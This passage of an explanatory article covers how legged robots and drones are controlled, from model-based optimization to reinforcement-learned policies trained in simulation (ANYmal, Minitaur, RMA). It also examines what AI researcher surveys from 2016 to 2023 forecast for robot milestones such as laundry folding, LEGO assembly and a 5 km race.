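# Physical-world AI capabilities that arrived faster than forecast

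## How robots are controlled, and what counts as arriving early

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense the physical world and act in it. Robotics forecasters have a reputation for optimism, but some abilities seem to have arrived earlier than expected, mainly in robots that walk and run and in drones that race human pilots. Whether they did depends partly on how these machines work and partly on what forecasters actually predicted.

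Locomotion means moving the robot's own body through the world by legs, wheels or flight. Manipulation means changing the state of other objects by grasping, moving, folding or assembling them. Both depend on control, the moment-to-moment choice of motor commands that makes an intended movement happen. A standing bus passenger who shifts weight as the driver brakes is solving a control problem.

These categories overlap slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) classes drone flight control as locomotion but drone racing as navigation, because the aim of a race is to get somewhere. Under the broader definition above, drone racing is locomotion.

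Engineers usually split a legged robot's software into layers that run at different speeds. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controllers of individual motors update about 200 to 1,000 times a second, the locomotion controller about 50 to 200 times, and the software that interprets the scene and plans a route fewer than 30 times. Most of what follows concerns the locomotion layer, which controls the robot's balance.

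### Computing motion from equations

Around 2015 the standard way to make a legged robot walk was to write down its physics and compute motions from the equations. Wensing, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, give the central equation of this model-based approach, which in shortened notation reads

$$M\dot{v} + c + g = B\tau + Af$$

This is Newton's second law for a body with many joints. $v$ is the robot's velocity, including that of its joints, and $\dot{v}$ is its acceleration. The left side contains the robot's inertia ($M$, which changes with its posture), the Coriolis and centrifugal forces ($c$) and gravity ($g$). The right side contains the motor torques $\tau$ and the contact forces $f$ between robot and ground, which the matrices $B$ and $A$ assign to the correct parts of the body. The engineer chooses a quantity to minimize, such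 as energy consumption or distance from a target. A computer then searches for the motion that minimizes it while obeying the equation, staying within the limits of the joints and motors, and keeping the feet from passing through the floor.

In full generality, that search is too slow to run while the robot is walking. The robot has many joints, and because the ground pushes only on planted feet, the equations change abruptly at every touchdown. To simplify the problem, engineers often fixed in advance the order in which the feet would land and lift. They also replaced the full model of the robot with a simpler one, such as the linear inverted pendulum, which keeps the centre of mass and the contact points but ignores the joint angles.

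Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe the modular controllers that engineers had built for four-legged robots. One module treats the robot as a point mass on a massless leg and calculates where the foot should land. Another plans the foot's path, and a simple feedback loop moves the joints to follow it. Engineers spent months tuning such modules by hand, and often had to start again for a new robot or even a new manoeuvre.

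This scheme assumes that a planted foot will stay put and that the ground will supply a certain sideways force. When the foot slips, the rest of the planned motion no longer fits the situation. Engineers usually added rules that detected the slip and triggered a scripted reflex. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues explain in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) that this detection commonly relied on hand-tuned thresholds and could become erratic in mud, snow or vegetation. When they tested a strong controller of this type on a wet whiteboard, the robot lost its balance, swung its legs aggressively and fell.

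Two-legged robots had a related difficulty. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that their controller solved a small optimization problem at each instant, which changed size whenever a foot touched down, lifted or began to slip. These changes made the motor commands jump, which could make the robot oscillate. They ended up adding and removing the constraints gradually.

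The contest in that title took place in California in June 2015. DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave each team an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, such as opening a door, turning a valve and climbing steps. Remote human operators picked out targets, and software on most of the robots handled balance. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, a couple of the two dozen robots completed the course, while others missed objects they tried to grasp, walked into walls or toppled over. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), from the team that came second, describes a humanoid that goes through doors in tens of seconds, largely unattended.

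Some of the falls of 2015 probably had causes other than the equations. Atkeson and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts and found major operator errors in all of the top six teams, along with software bugs that had survived extensive testing. Their own humanoid used model-based control and didn't fall. Later, Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reported that Spot, the company's commercial four-legged robot, averaged hundreds of hours between falls under a model-based controller. Model-based control could make robots walk well, but it handled variety poorly, because each new kind of ground or mishap tended to need new engineering, and a fix for one case risked making another worse.

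### Learning motion by trial and error

Each knee motor in a four-legged robot needs a new command fifty times a second. In the learned approach, these commands come from a policy, which is a function that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In practice, the policy is a small neural network.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained such a policy for ANYmal, a robot about the size of a medium dog, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The policy's inputs include the body's velocity and tilt, the angle and speed of every joint, the previous commands, and 108 measurements of the height of the nearby ground. All but the ground heights are proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, forces and orientation without cameras or laser scanners. The policy's output for the knee is one number, a target angle.

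A simpler and faster controller converts the target into torque. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, give the usual rule:

$$\tau = k_p(a - \theta) - k_d\dot{\theta}$$

Here $a$ is the target angle, $\theta$ the actual angle and $\dot{\theta}$ the speed of the joint. The knee moves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target while a damper resisted. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses $k_p = 20$ and $k_d = 0.5$. If the target is 0.1 radian (about six degrees) ahead and the knee is already turning towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 20 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 newton-metres. This calculation can run a thousand times a second, while the policy picks a new target only 50 times a second. The policy always picks a new target before the knee settles at the previous one.

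The reward is a number that the training program computes after every time step to measure the robot's success. In the ANYmal example, the main term is $\exp(-\|v^* - v\|^2/0.25)$, where $v^*$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ the actual one. It equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and drops to about 0.37 when the error is half a metre per second. Other terms subtract points for high torques, jerky joint movements and collisions, or add points for longer steps, but none prescribes a gait.

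Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error to raise the total reward the robot can expect,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the command and $r$ the reward. The sum matters. A knee command may earn a perfectly good reward now and still tip the robot over half a second later, and the fall then costs all the reward that further walking would have earned.

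Trial and error on this scale would wreck a real robot, so researchers run the trials in a physics simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the ground would move. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card. Their main training run took under 20 minutes and covered about 147 million decisions, equivalent to 34 days of continuous walking at 50 decisions a second.

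Researchers call many of these methods "model-free", but Ha and colleagues advise readers to treat the term with some skepticism, since the simulator is itself a model of physics. The main difference from model-based control is when the hard computation happens. A model-based controller has to search for a motion while the robot is moving, so it needs a simplified model of the robot. With a trained policy, the search happens beforehand, in a much more complete simulation. Hwangbo and colleagues measured 25 microseconds for one decision by their policy.

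The simulator, though, is wrong in many small ways. Real motors heat up and respond differently, signals arrive late, and a robot's soft feet deform, while most simulated feet are rigid. Researchers call this discrepancy the sim-to-real gap or reality gap, though *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) treats it as many separate gaps. A policy can also exploit a quirk that exists only in the simulation. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan and colleagues (2018) transferred a policy from an unimproved simulator to their small robot, Minitaur, which fell immediately. After they modelled the motors and delays better, it galloped at 1.18 metres per second, compared with 1.34 in simulation.

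One remedy is better simulation, including learned models of the motors. The other is to train a policy that can tolerate the simulator's errors. In this method, called domain randomization, the training program varies friction, masses, delays and other settings, and rewards the policy for performing well across the whole range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hoped that with enough variety, the real world might look like "just another variation".

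For the knee, this means no single friction value is safe to rely on. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, shoved it every ten seconds, and added errors of up to 0.01 radian to the joint angles that the policy received. Frey and colleagues point out that the resulting behaviour, though robust, is an average solution that doesn't fit any particular robot or terrain perfectly. The ranges also need careful tuning. Later refinements, such as teacher-student training, in which one policy learns from another that has better information, recover some of the lost performance.

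Domain randomization was used for manipulation before it was used for legged locomotion. Tobin and colleagues used it to locate objects for a robot arm to grasp, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used it to make an arm push an object to a chosen spot. If locomotion later advanced faster, that can't simply be because manipulation researchers lacked the technique.

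### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters underpredict a milestone (a described achievement) when it arrives earlier than they expected, and overpredict it when it arrives later. If a group forecast a robotic feat for 2030 and a robot managed it in 2025, the group underpredicted it by five years.

A claim that something came "faster than forecast" therefore needs a dated forecast, a stated test and an arrival date. Much of the record doesn't meet this standard. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to judge. Even for the precise ones, the information needed to check them could be hard to find.

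The dated forecast has to exist before the event, and it should include a probability. Surveys of AI researchers typically yield a median forecast, the date by which the forecasters as a group gave the milestone a 50% chance. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about half their milestones should arrive before the median date, so one early arrival proves very little. A tendency shows up only across many milestones, and those that depend on the same technique may well arrive early together. Soon after a survey, early arrivals are also the only errors anyone can confirm, because a milestone can't be counted as late until its forecast date has passed.

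The stated test must be clear enough for people to agree on whether the thing happened. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, says that measuring accuracy requires both this clarity and a numerical probability. Atkeson and colleagues, for example, wrote that they believed follow-up contests would bring "dramatic improvements in robot performance". This can't count as a hit or a miss, even though many readers would now call it correct, because it has no date, no measure of "dramatic", and a condition attached.

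The date a robot skill arrived depends on what counts as arrival. Tang and colleagues grade learned robot skills on six levels, from success in simulation only, through laboratory and field trials, to use in commercial products. Learned walking on four legs worked on a flat laboratory floor by 2019 and on natural terrain by 2020, and by 2024 several companies had reported building it into their robots. A forecast of 2022 for "robots that learn to walk" could be too late or too early, depending on which of these the question meant.

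Surprise that people report after the event is a weaker kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues, whose robot crossed mud and snow after training only on rigid simulated ground, write that before their work one could have believed that the limits of simulators fundamentally constrained such training. Many roboticists may well have believed this, but Lee and colleagues name nobody who did and give no year by which anyone expected the obstacle to be overcome.

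Robots also sometimes do worse than expected. After the 2015 contest, Atkeson and colleagues were surprised at how many wheeled and tracked robots lost their balance. If that surprise counted as a forecast, the forecast would have been too optimistic about locomotion, which is the opposite of the pattern people now describe. Researchers rarely write papers to report that a robot did about as well as expected, so even a large collection of surprises can't show how often forecasters were wrong.

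## What forecasters expected of robots, 2016 to 2023

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team wrote to 1,634 people, and 352 replied. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the group's forecasts for 32 milestones. Three of the milestones need a robot body:

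| Milestone | Respondents | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Match the "median human clothing store employee" at folding laundry, in both quality and speed | 30 | 5.6 years |
| With a "bipedal robot body", outrun "the fastest human runners" over 5 km of city streets | 28 | 11.8 years |
| Build "any LEGO set" from its parts and printed instructions, with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 35 | 8.4 years |

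These tasks set different standards. The laundry robot only has to match the quality and speed of an ordinary shop employee, while the running robot has to beat the best human runners. The LEGO robot isn't compared with humans and has no time limit, but it has to assemble every set on the market using general-purpose hardware. If one milestone arrives before another, the difference in standards could be the reason as much as the difference between running and working with hands.

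Grace and colleagues asked researchers when each milestone would be feasible, not when somebody would achieve it. They counted a milestone as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A lab that could build a robot that assembles LEGO sets, but has no reason to, would satisfy that definition without leaving any public evidence. So a missing demonstration doesn't strictly prove that a forecast was too early. A successful demonstration is much better evidence about feasibility, and it implies that the task became feasible some time before.

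Most of the respondents probably had no special knowledge of robots, since the two conferences cover machine learning in general. Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who had asked a broader group when machines would match humans generally. The median answer was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists, 2061 among his AI experts, and 2057 in the Grace survey. These medians are close, but the groups might still have disagreed about running or folding.

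### Why the 5 km forecast has two dates

Grace and colleagues used two framings to ask when a milestone would be feasible. In the fixed-probabilities framing, some respondents said how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both framings produce three points on the same curve, so they should lead to the same forecast.

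Grace and colleagues found that forecasts differed between two framings of every timing question, and respondents who were given fixed years usually forecast later dates. When the team repeated the survey in 2023, respondents in one framing expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while respondents in the other expected it in 34.

Since nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts, Grace and colleagues combined the two. For each respondent $i$ they took the three answers and fitted a curve $F_i(t)$, the probability that the milestone is feasible within $t$ years. They used the gamma distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve often used for waiting times. Then they averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

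$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The median wait is the value of $t$ at which $\bar{F}(t)$ reaches 0.5. For the race, this is 11.8 years from mid-2016, or early 2028.

The 2026 date comes from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* that compares the 2016 forecasts with what happened later. His dates for laundry (2021.5) and LEGO (2026) match only the median answers from respondents who were given fixed probabilities, which were 5.5 and 10 years. His 2026 date for the race therefore very likely comes from that group's answer of ten years too. Neither date is a mistake, since the 2028 date summarizes all 28 respondents rather than one group.

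The choice of summary also changes how forecasts for running compare with those for handling objects. In Alexander's tabulation, the researchers expected the race and the LEGO robot in the same year. In the combined forecast, the LEGO robot comes 3.4 years before the race. The combined figures give more support to the claim that forecasters underrated legs relative to hands, but using them for that claim requires a reason for preferring them.

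Neither summary shows how widely the respondents disagreed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2016 answers separately for each framing. Fourteen people estimated how many years it would take for robots to have an even chance of being able to fold laundry, and their answers ranged from 1 to 100. For LEGO, thirteen people gave answers from 0 to 60 years, with the middle half between 5 and 15. With groups this small, a few different respondents could have moved the median by years.

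Alexander also shortened the milestone descriptions and dropped some of their conditions. His laundry milestone is to fold "as well as the best humans", which is a higher standard of skill than the survey's median shop employee but has no speed requirement. His race is a 5K against the best humans, with no mention of city streets or two legs, so a four-legged robot on a running track would seem to qualify. His LEGO label omits the ban on specialized hardware. Judging a robot by these labels could easily lead to a different verdict than judging it by the survey.

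### The later surveys

Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in late 2019, again among authors from the two conferences, and used 296 responses in their forecasting analysis. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", because that is easier to check than feasibility. This should push the dates later, since a milestone can be feasible before anyone achieves it. They dropped the race milestone and kept the LEGO one, but allowed specialized hardware, which makes the task easier. They also added a milestone for a robot that assembles an IKEA chair faster than the median human.

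In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median waits were 10 years for laundry, 9 for LEGO and 5.5 for the chair. For laundry, the fixed-years group's median answer was a 50% chance within five years. That meant about 2024, compared with about 2029 in the fixed-probabilities framing, so this time the fixed-years group was more optimistic. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues had changed the years on offer from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. If people take the offered years as a hint about what is reasonable, nearer years would produce nearer forecasts. With 19 respondents in one group and 17 in the other, the difference could also be chance.

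Grace's team repeated the original survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents drawn from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers both surveys. Each task in the 2023 survey received about 250 forecasts, compared with about 30 in 2016. The wording of the three robot milestones stayed the same.

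| Survey | Source of the dates | 5 km race | Laundry | LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, framings combined | Grace and colleagues | early 2028 | start of 2022 | late 2024 |
| 2016, Alexander's tabulation | Alexander | 2026 | 2021.5 | 2026 |
| 2019, fixed probabilities | Zhang and colleagues | not asked | late 2029 | late 2028 (specialized hardware allowed) |
| 2022, Alexander's tabulation | Alexander | 2032 | 2027 | 2027 |
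| 2023, framings combined | Grace and colleagues | by 2033, last of the three | by 2033, first of the three | by 2033, between the others |

Grace and colleagues chart the 2023 medians for individual tasks but do not print the numbers, so the last row is vague. They do give figures for the change since 2022 in the fixed-probabilities framing. The average wait for the race, with extreme answers trimmed, fell by about 3.5 years, while the waits for laundry and LEGO hardly changed.

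That looks like a weak sign that researchers had noticed the progress in legged robots. The 95% confidence interval for the race runs from 0.3 to 6.8 years, and the result (p = 0.036) is one of 39 such comparisons. About two of those would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no opinions had changed. Many forecasts unrelated to robots also shifted to earlier dates that year, after the release of ChatGPT.

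The 2023 survey added one physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence request. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the median wait as 17 years, or until about 2040. Researchers evidently didn't expect robots to do all manual work soon, since they put wiring a house well after outrunning the best humans.

### Do forecasters just name a comfortable distance?

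In Alexander's tabulation, the forecast for the race moved from 2026 to 2032 between 2016 and 2022, so the race was still ten years away. The forecast for laundry went from 5.5 years away to 5.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing an attitude rather than estimating a date. He starts from Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to land about 30 years ahead. He argues that a respondent who answers "six years" might mean "hard, but not impossible, and I support the people working on it", and would mean the same in 2016 as in 2022, so the predicted date would move later as the years passed.

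Comparing the two surveys gives a rough test of this. If respondents had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, their forecast date should not change. If they always say a milestone is the same number of years away, the date should move six years later. Across the 32 milestones, Alexander found a median shift of three years later, halfway between the two. The shifts for the robot milestones varied widely, from 6 years for the race and 5.5 for laundry to only 1 for LEGO.

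A forecaster can keep predicting that a milestone is ten years away without being inconsistent. Suppose they give it about a 7% chance of arriving in any given year, because it needs an idea that could come at any time. It then has about an even chance of arriving within ten years. If six years pass without the idea, the yearly chance is still 7%, so the even-chance date is again ten years away. The forecaster could therefore have said 2026 in 2016 and 2032 in 2022.

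But this holds only if six years of research brought the goal no closer. That is harder to believe about running robots than about some mathematical problems, because learned controllers had gone from laboratory floors to natural terrain by 2020, though on four-legged robots. A forecaster who followed that work had some reason to predict a shorter wait.

Alexander's best evidence that respondents weren't following events comes from outside robotics. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professional poker players, which the judges he cites accepted as meeting the survey's poker milestone. The 2022 respondents still predicted that milestone for 2027. People who overlooked a famous result in their own field may well have overlooked results in robotics too. The judges also ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that respondents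 had placed four to ten years away.

The 2022 forecasts are therefore a poor measure of surprise. Almost any success in the mid-2020s looks early compared with them, perhaps because the respondents hadn't kept up. The choice of survey matters especially for the race. A first win in mid-2027 would be late by Alexander's 2016 date, slightly early by the combined 2016 date, and about five years early by the 2022 date.

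### How accurate was the 2016 group?

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts on all subjects and found no lean in either direction: six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a post on the EA Forum, used a more formal measure, the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ given to each event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

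$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 2016 group scored 0.21.

That is only a little better than answering 50% every time. Assigning the forecasts to milestones at random gave 0.31 in the one draw reported, and the post concludes that the experts had some idea of which areas would move fastest. This is modest support for the 2016 forecasts, but more than anyone has found for the 2022 ones. Alexander calculated a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the actual order.

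The post's author also judged that, compared with the forecasts, AI had progressed faster in text generation and coding and slower in game playing and robotics. "Robotics" here can only mean the three milestones above. In 2023 just one of them, laundry, had passed its median date, while the dates for LEGO and the race were still in the future. The finding therefore shows only that robots were late at folding clothes, which does not rule out their arriving early at other tasks.

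### What nobody asked

None of the four surveys had a question about four-legged robots, drone racing, walking over rough ground, climbing stairs, jumping or flying. Apart from driving, the only question about locomotion was on the 5 km race. The four questions about manipulation were on laundry, LEGO, the IKEA chair and house wiring.

This is a serious gap, because the best-known examples of robots beating expectations are quadrupeds and racing drones, and these surveys included no forecasts for either. A single race can't show whether researchers systematically underrated locomotion, because it may have been an unusually easy or hard example and there are no others to average it with.

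Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is one of the few people to have predicted dates for both robot dexterity and navigation. He posted a list of predictions on his blog on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every January since. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040. For a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, including the steps and the clutter, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

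Brooks gave the same date, 2030, for an expensive robot that could move around a home and for dexterous hands that people could buy. His earlier date for home mobility, 2026, was for a demonstration. As far as the list shows, he didn't think that moving around a home would be much easier to turn into a product than a good hand.

His phrasing also limits what the grading can show, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives too soon. If home robots take until 2060, all his dates for them will still count as correct. Of all these dates, only the hoped-for 2040 for hands could turn out too optimistic.

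## Four-legged robots trained in simulation, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, small four-legged robots were walking in laboratories with learned controllers. By January 2022, a larger robot with a learned controller had walked a 2.2 km mountain trail in Switzerland without falling.

Teaching robots to walk through learning was already an old idea, which Ha and colleagues trace back more than two decades. In most of the early work, an engineer wrote the controller and used reinforcement learning only to tune a few numbers in it. DARPA's later Learning Locomotion programme gave six teams the same small robot. Four completed the final challenge in 2009 with software that relied mostly on conventional planning and optimization and used learning for only a small part.

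Deep neural networks could represent a much wider range of movements, but they needed far more training. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained the small robot Minitaur in the real world, using an algorithm that needed only a modest number of trials. Tan and colleagues trained Minitaur in simulation the same year. Their method depended on an accurate equation for the motors, which they could write because Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly. Larger robots usually have gears, springs or hydraulics in between.

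### Learning the motors first

ANYmal weighs about 32 kg and has twelve powered joints. In each joint an electric motor turns a gearbox, which stretches a spring, which moves the leg. An earlier attempt to describe this mechanism with equations needed nearly a hundred parameters. For their 2019 system, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations with an actuator network, a small neural network that predicts the torque a joint will really produce:

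$$\hat{\tau}_t = f(e_t, e_{t-1}, e_{t-2}, \dot{\theta}_t, \dot{\theta}_{t-1}, \dot{\theta}_{t-2})$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the commanded and actual angle, $\dot{\theta}$ is the joint's speed, and the three readings are 0.01 seconds apart. The older readings matter because commands arrive late and the spring takes time to stretch, so the torque depends partly on what happened a moment ago.

To collect data, the team moved the robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles a second while people disturbed the robot by hand. Recording its 12 identical joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples in under four minutes. On data from later walking experiments, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a formula that assumed a perfect motor.

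The simulator then used ordinary physics for the robot's rigid parts and the network for its motors. Training a walking policy took four hours on one desktop computer. Walking uses torque and shakes the joints, so a policy fully penalized for both from the start can do fairly well by standing still. To prevent this, Hwangbo and colleagues started the penalties at 30% of their final strength and raised them gradually. This kind of schedule, which makes training harder as the policy improves, is called a curriculum.

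The researchers compared their learned policy with the best existing model-based controller for ANYmal on the same robot. Both controllers received the same random commands, one every two seconds for 30 seconds. The learned policy missed the commanded speed by 0.14 metres per second on average, compared with 0.23 for the older controller, and used about a fifth less mechanical power. A second policy raised ANYmal's top speed from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested, including one almost upside down. It had succeeded on its first attempt on the real robot, but it succeeded from all nine positions only after the team relaxed a limit on joint speed.

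The actuator network seems to have been essential. The team trained two more policies in the same way, one with the perfect-motor formula and one with a conventional motor model they had tuned for over a week. On the real robot, neither could take a step without falling.

The locomotion itself was modest, though. An MIT robot built for speed had already run at more than 5 metres per second. ANYmal's learned policies worked on a flat laboratory floor, and each skill needed its own network. The advance was that policies trained for a few hours in simulation outperformed a controller that engineers had tuned for years.

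### A teacher that knows the ground

Outdoors, a robot without cameras has to infer the shape of the ground through contact. A foot that stops earlier than expected has probably hit a step, and one that keeps moving after landing is probably slipping. A single reading of the joints is rarely enough to tell, so Lee and colleagues gave their 2020 policy the last two seconds of proprioceptive data.

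A policy with a shorter memory, trained directly by reinforcement learning, couldn't walk on a slope or get over a step even in simulation. It had to learn to walk and to interpret its own history at the same time, and the reward gave it too little guidance.

They therefore split the task. First they trained a teacher policy, which receives information that only the simulator can supply: the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any pushes. Since this policy has nothing to infer, it learns to walk fairly quickly. Then they trained a student policy, which receives only proprioception, to imitate the teacher by minimizing

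$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a} - a)^2 + (\bar{l} - l)^2$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $a$ are the commands of the teacher and the student. $\bar{l}$ is the teacher network's compressed description of the terrain, and $l$ is the student's estimate of it. During this stage the student controls the simulated robot, while the teacher supplies the correct command for every situation that results. The student therefore gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get by watching perfect walks.

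The training program also adjusted the terrain to suit the policy's ability. The simulator built hills, steps and stairs from a few numbers, such as step height. For each terrain, the program measured how much of the time the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second. It favoured terrains where the robot did so 50% to 90% of the time, dropped the others, and tried small variations on the ones it kept. A policy trained on randomly chosen terrain did clearly worse, because many of its attempts ended in early falls that taught it little.

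The controller combined a learned policy with a built-in stepping rhythm, which the policy could speed up, slow down or modify, and the robot only ever trotted.

### What the reward contains

The teacher's reward is typical of the field. At each time step it is

$$r = 0.05\,r_{lv} + 0.05\,r_{av} + 0.04\,r_b + 0.01\,r_{fc} + 0.02\,r_{bc} + 0.025\,r_s + 0.00002\,r_\tau$$

| Term | Meaning | Value |
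|---|---|---|
| $r_{lv}$ | Speed $v$ in the commanded direction | $e^{-2(v-0.6)^2}$ below 0.6 m/s, otherwise 1 |
| $r_{av}$ | Turning rate $\omega$ in the commanded direction | $e^{-1.5(\omega-0.6)^2}$ below 0.6 rad/s, otherwise 1 |
| $r_b$ | Steadiness, from sideways speed $v_o$ and rocking rate $\omega_o$ | $e^{-1.5v_o^2} + e^{-1.5\omega_o^2}$ |
| $r_{fc}$ | Foot clearance | Share of swinging feet that are above the nearby ground |
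| $r_{bc}$ | Collisions | Minus the number of contacts by parts other than the feet |
| $r_s$ | Smoothness | Minus the abruptness of changes in the foot targets |
| $r_\tau$ | Effort | Minus the sum of the joint torques |

Suppose the robot is told to walk forward while turning left. It moves at 0.4 metres per second, which contributes 0.046, and turns at 0.6 radians per second, which contributes 0.050. It drifts sideways at 0.1 metres per second and rocks at 0.4 radians per second, which together contribute 0.071. Both swinging feet are clear of the ground, which contributes 0.010, and nothing else touches it, which contributes 0. The abruptness is 0.02, which contributes −0.0005, and the torques add up to 120 newton-metres, which contributes −0.0024. The seven contributions add up to about 0.174.

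Now suppose one shin hits a step, which counts as one forbidden contact. The speed drops to 0.1 metres per second, and one of the two swinging feet is too low. If everything else stays the same, the reward falls to about 0.133. The contact penalty accounts for roughly half of the loss, and the lower speed for most of the rest.

In training, the reward for each future step counts 0.5% less than the one before, so a steady reward of 0.174 per step adds up to 0.174 / 0.005, or about 35. A fall that ends the run loses all of that, as much as the robot would lose over about 850 steps with a shin against an obstacle, so training strongly favours a clumsy recovery over a fall.

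On flat ground, the real ANYmal robot lifted its front feet about 13 cm, too low to clear a 16.8 cm step. When a foot hit the step, the robot raised it by up to 22.5 cm on the next swing and got over, a reflex that nobody had programmed.

### How well the blind robot walked

Lee and colleagues tested their learned policy in a forest against an older model-based controller. The learned policy averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the older controller averaged 0.20 on both. In thick vegetation the learned policy averaged 0.25, and there is no figure for the older controller. These averages overstate the older controller's performance because they leave out its falls, after which a person had to set the robot upright. The learned policy never failed in these tests.

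Indoors, the team loaded the robot with 10 kg, nearly a quarter of its weight, which it had never carried in training. It still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the model-based controller couldn't climb any. The policy also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in searching underground spaces, without a locomotion failure. People could steer the robots remotely but weren't allowed to touch them.

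Lee and colleagues wrote that no published work had shown dynamic walking in such varied natural terrain. But they judged their robot to be only about as robust on loose indoor debris as the state of the art, citing a controller from MIT and a 2019 video from the company Ghost Robotics. Their controller was a large improvement over other ANYmal controllers, but probably a smaller one over the best robots anywhere.

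Lee and colleagues acknowledged that, under this policy, the robot would walk off a cliff if someone commanded it to.

### Adapting within a second

Domain randomization alone tends to produce cautious walking. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the current conditions while the robot was walking.

Their training also begins with information from the simulator, in this case 17 numbers that include the load, its position, the friction and the strength of each motor. One network compresses these into eight numbers, $z$, and the policy uses $z$ when it chooses its commands. On a real robot the 17 numbers are unknown, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates $z$ from the last half second of movements and commands:

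$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50}, a_{t-50}, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

If the robot is carrying a heavy load, for example, its knees bend further than commanded, and the module can estimate the load from the difference. The estimate doesn't have to be physically correct. If extra weight and weak motors call for the same response, the module doesn't need to distinguish them.

Lee's student policy learned to reproduce the teacher's commands, while Kumar's module only filled in the missing input and left the policy unchanged. The module could therefore run more slowly than the policy, at ten times a second instead of a hundred. This suited Unitree's A1, a fairly cheap 12 kg Chinese robot with little onboard computing power. The policy had no built-in stepping rhythm, and the team didn't fit the simulator to the robot's motors. Training took about 27 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics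 card.

In simulation, with conditions changing during each run, the full system succeeded 73.5% of the time. A policy that was given the true conditions reached 76.2%, and one trained with domain randomization alone reached 62.4%. Using half a second of history therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement over domain randomization that came from knowing the true conditions.

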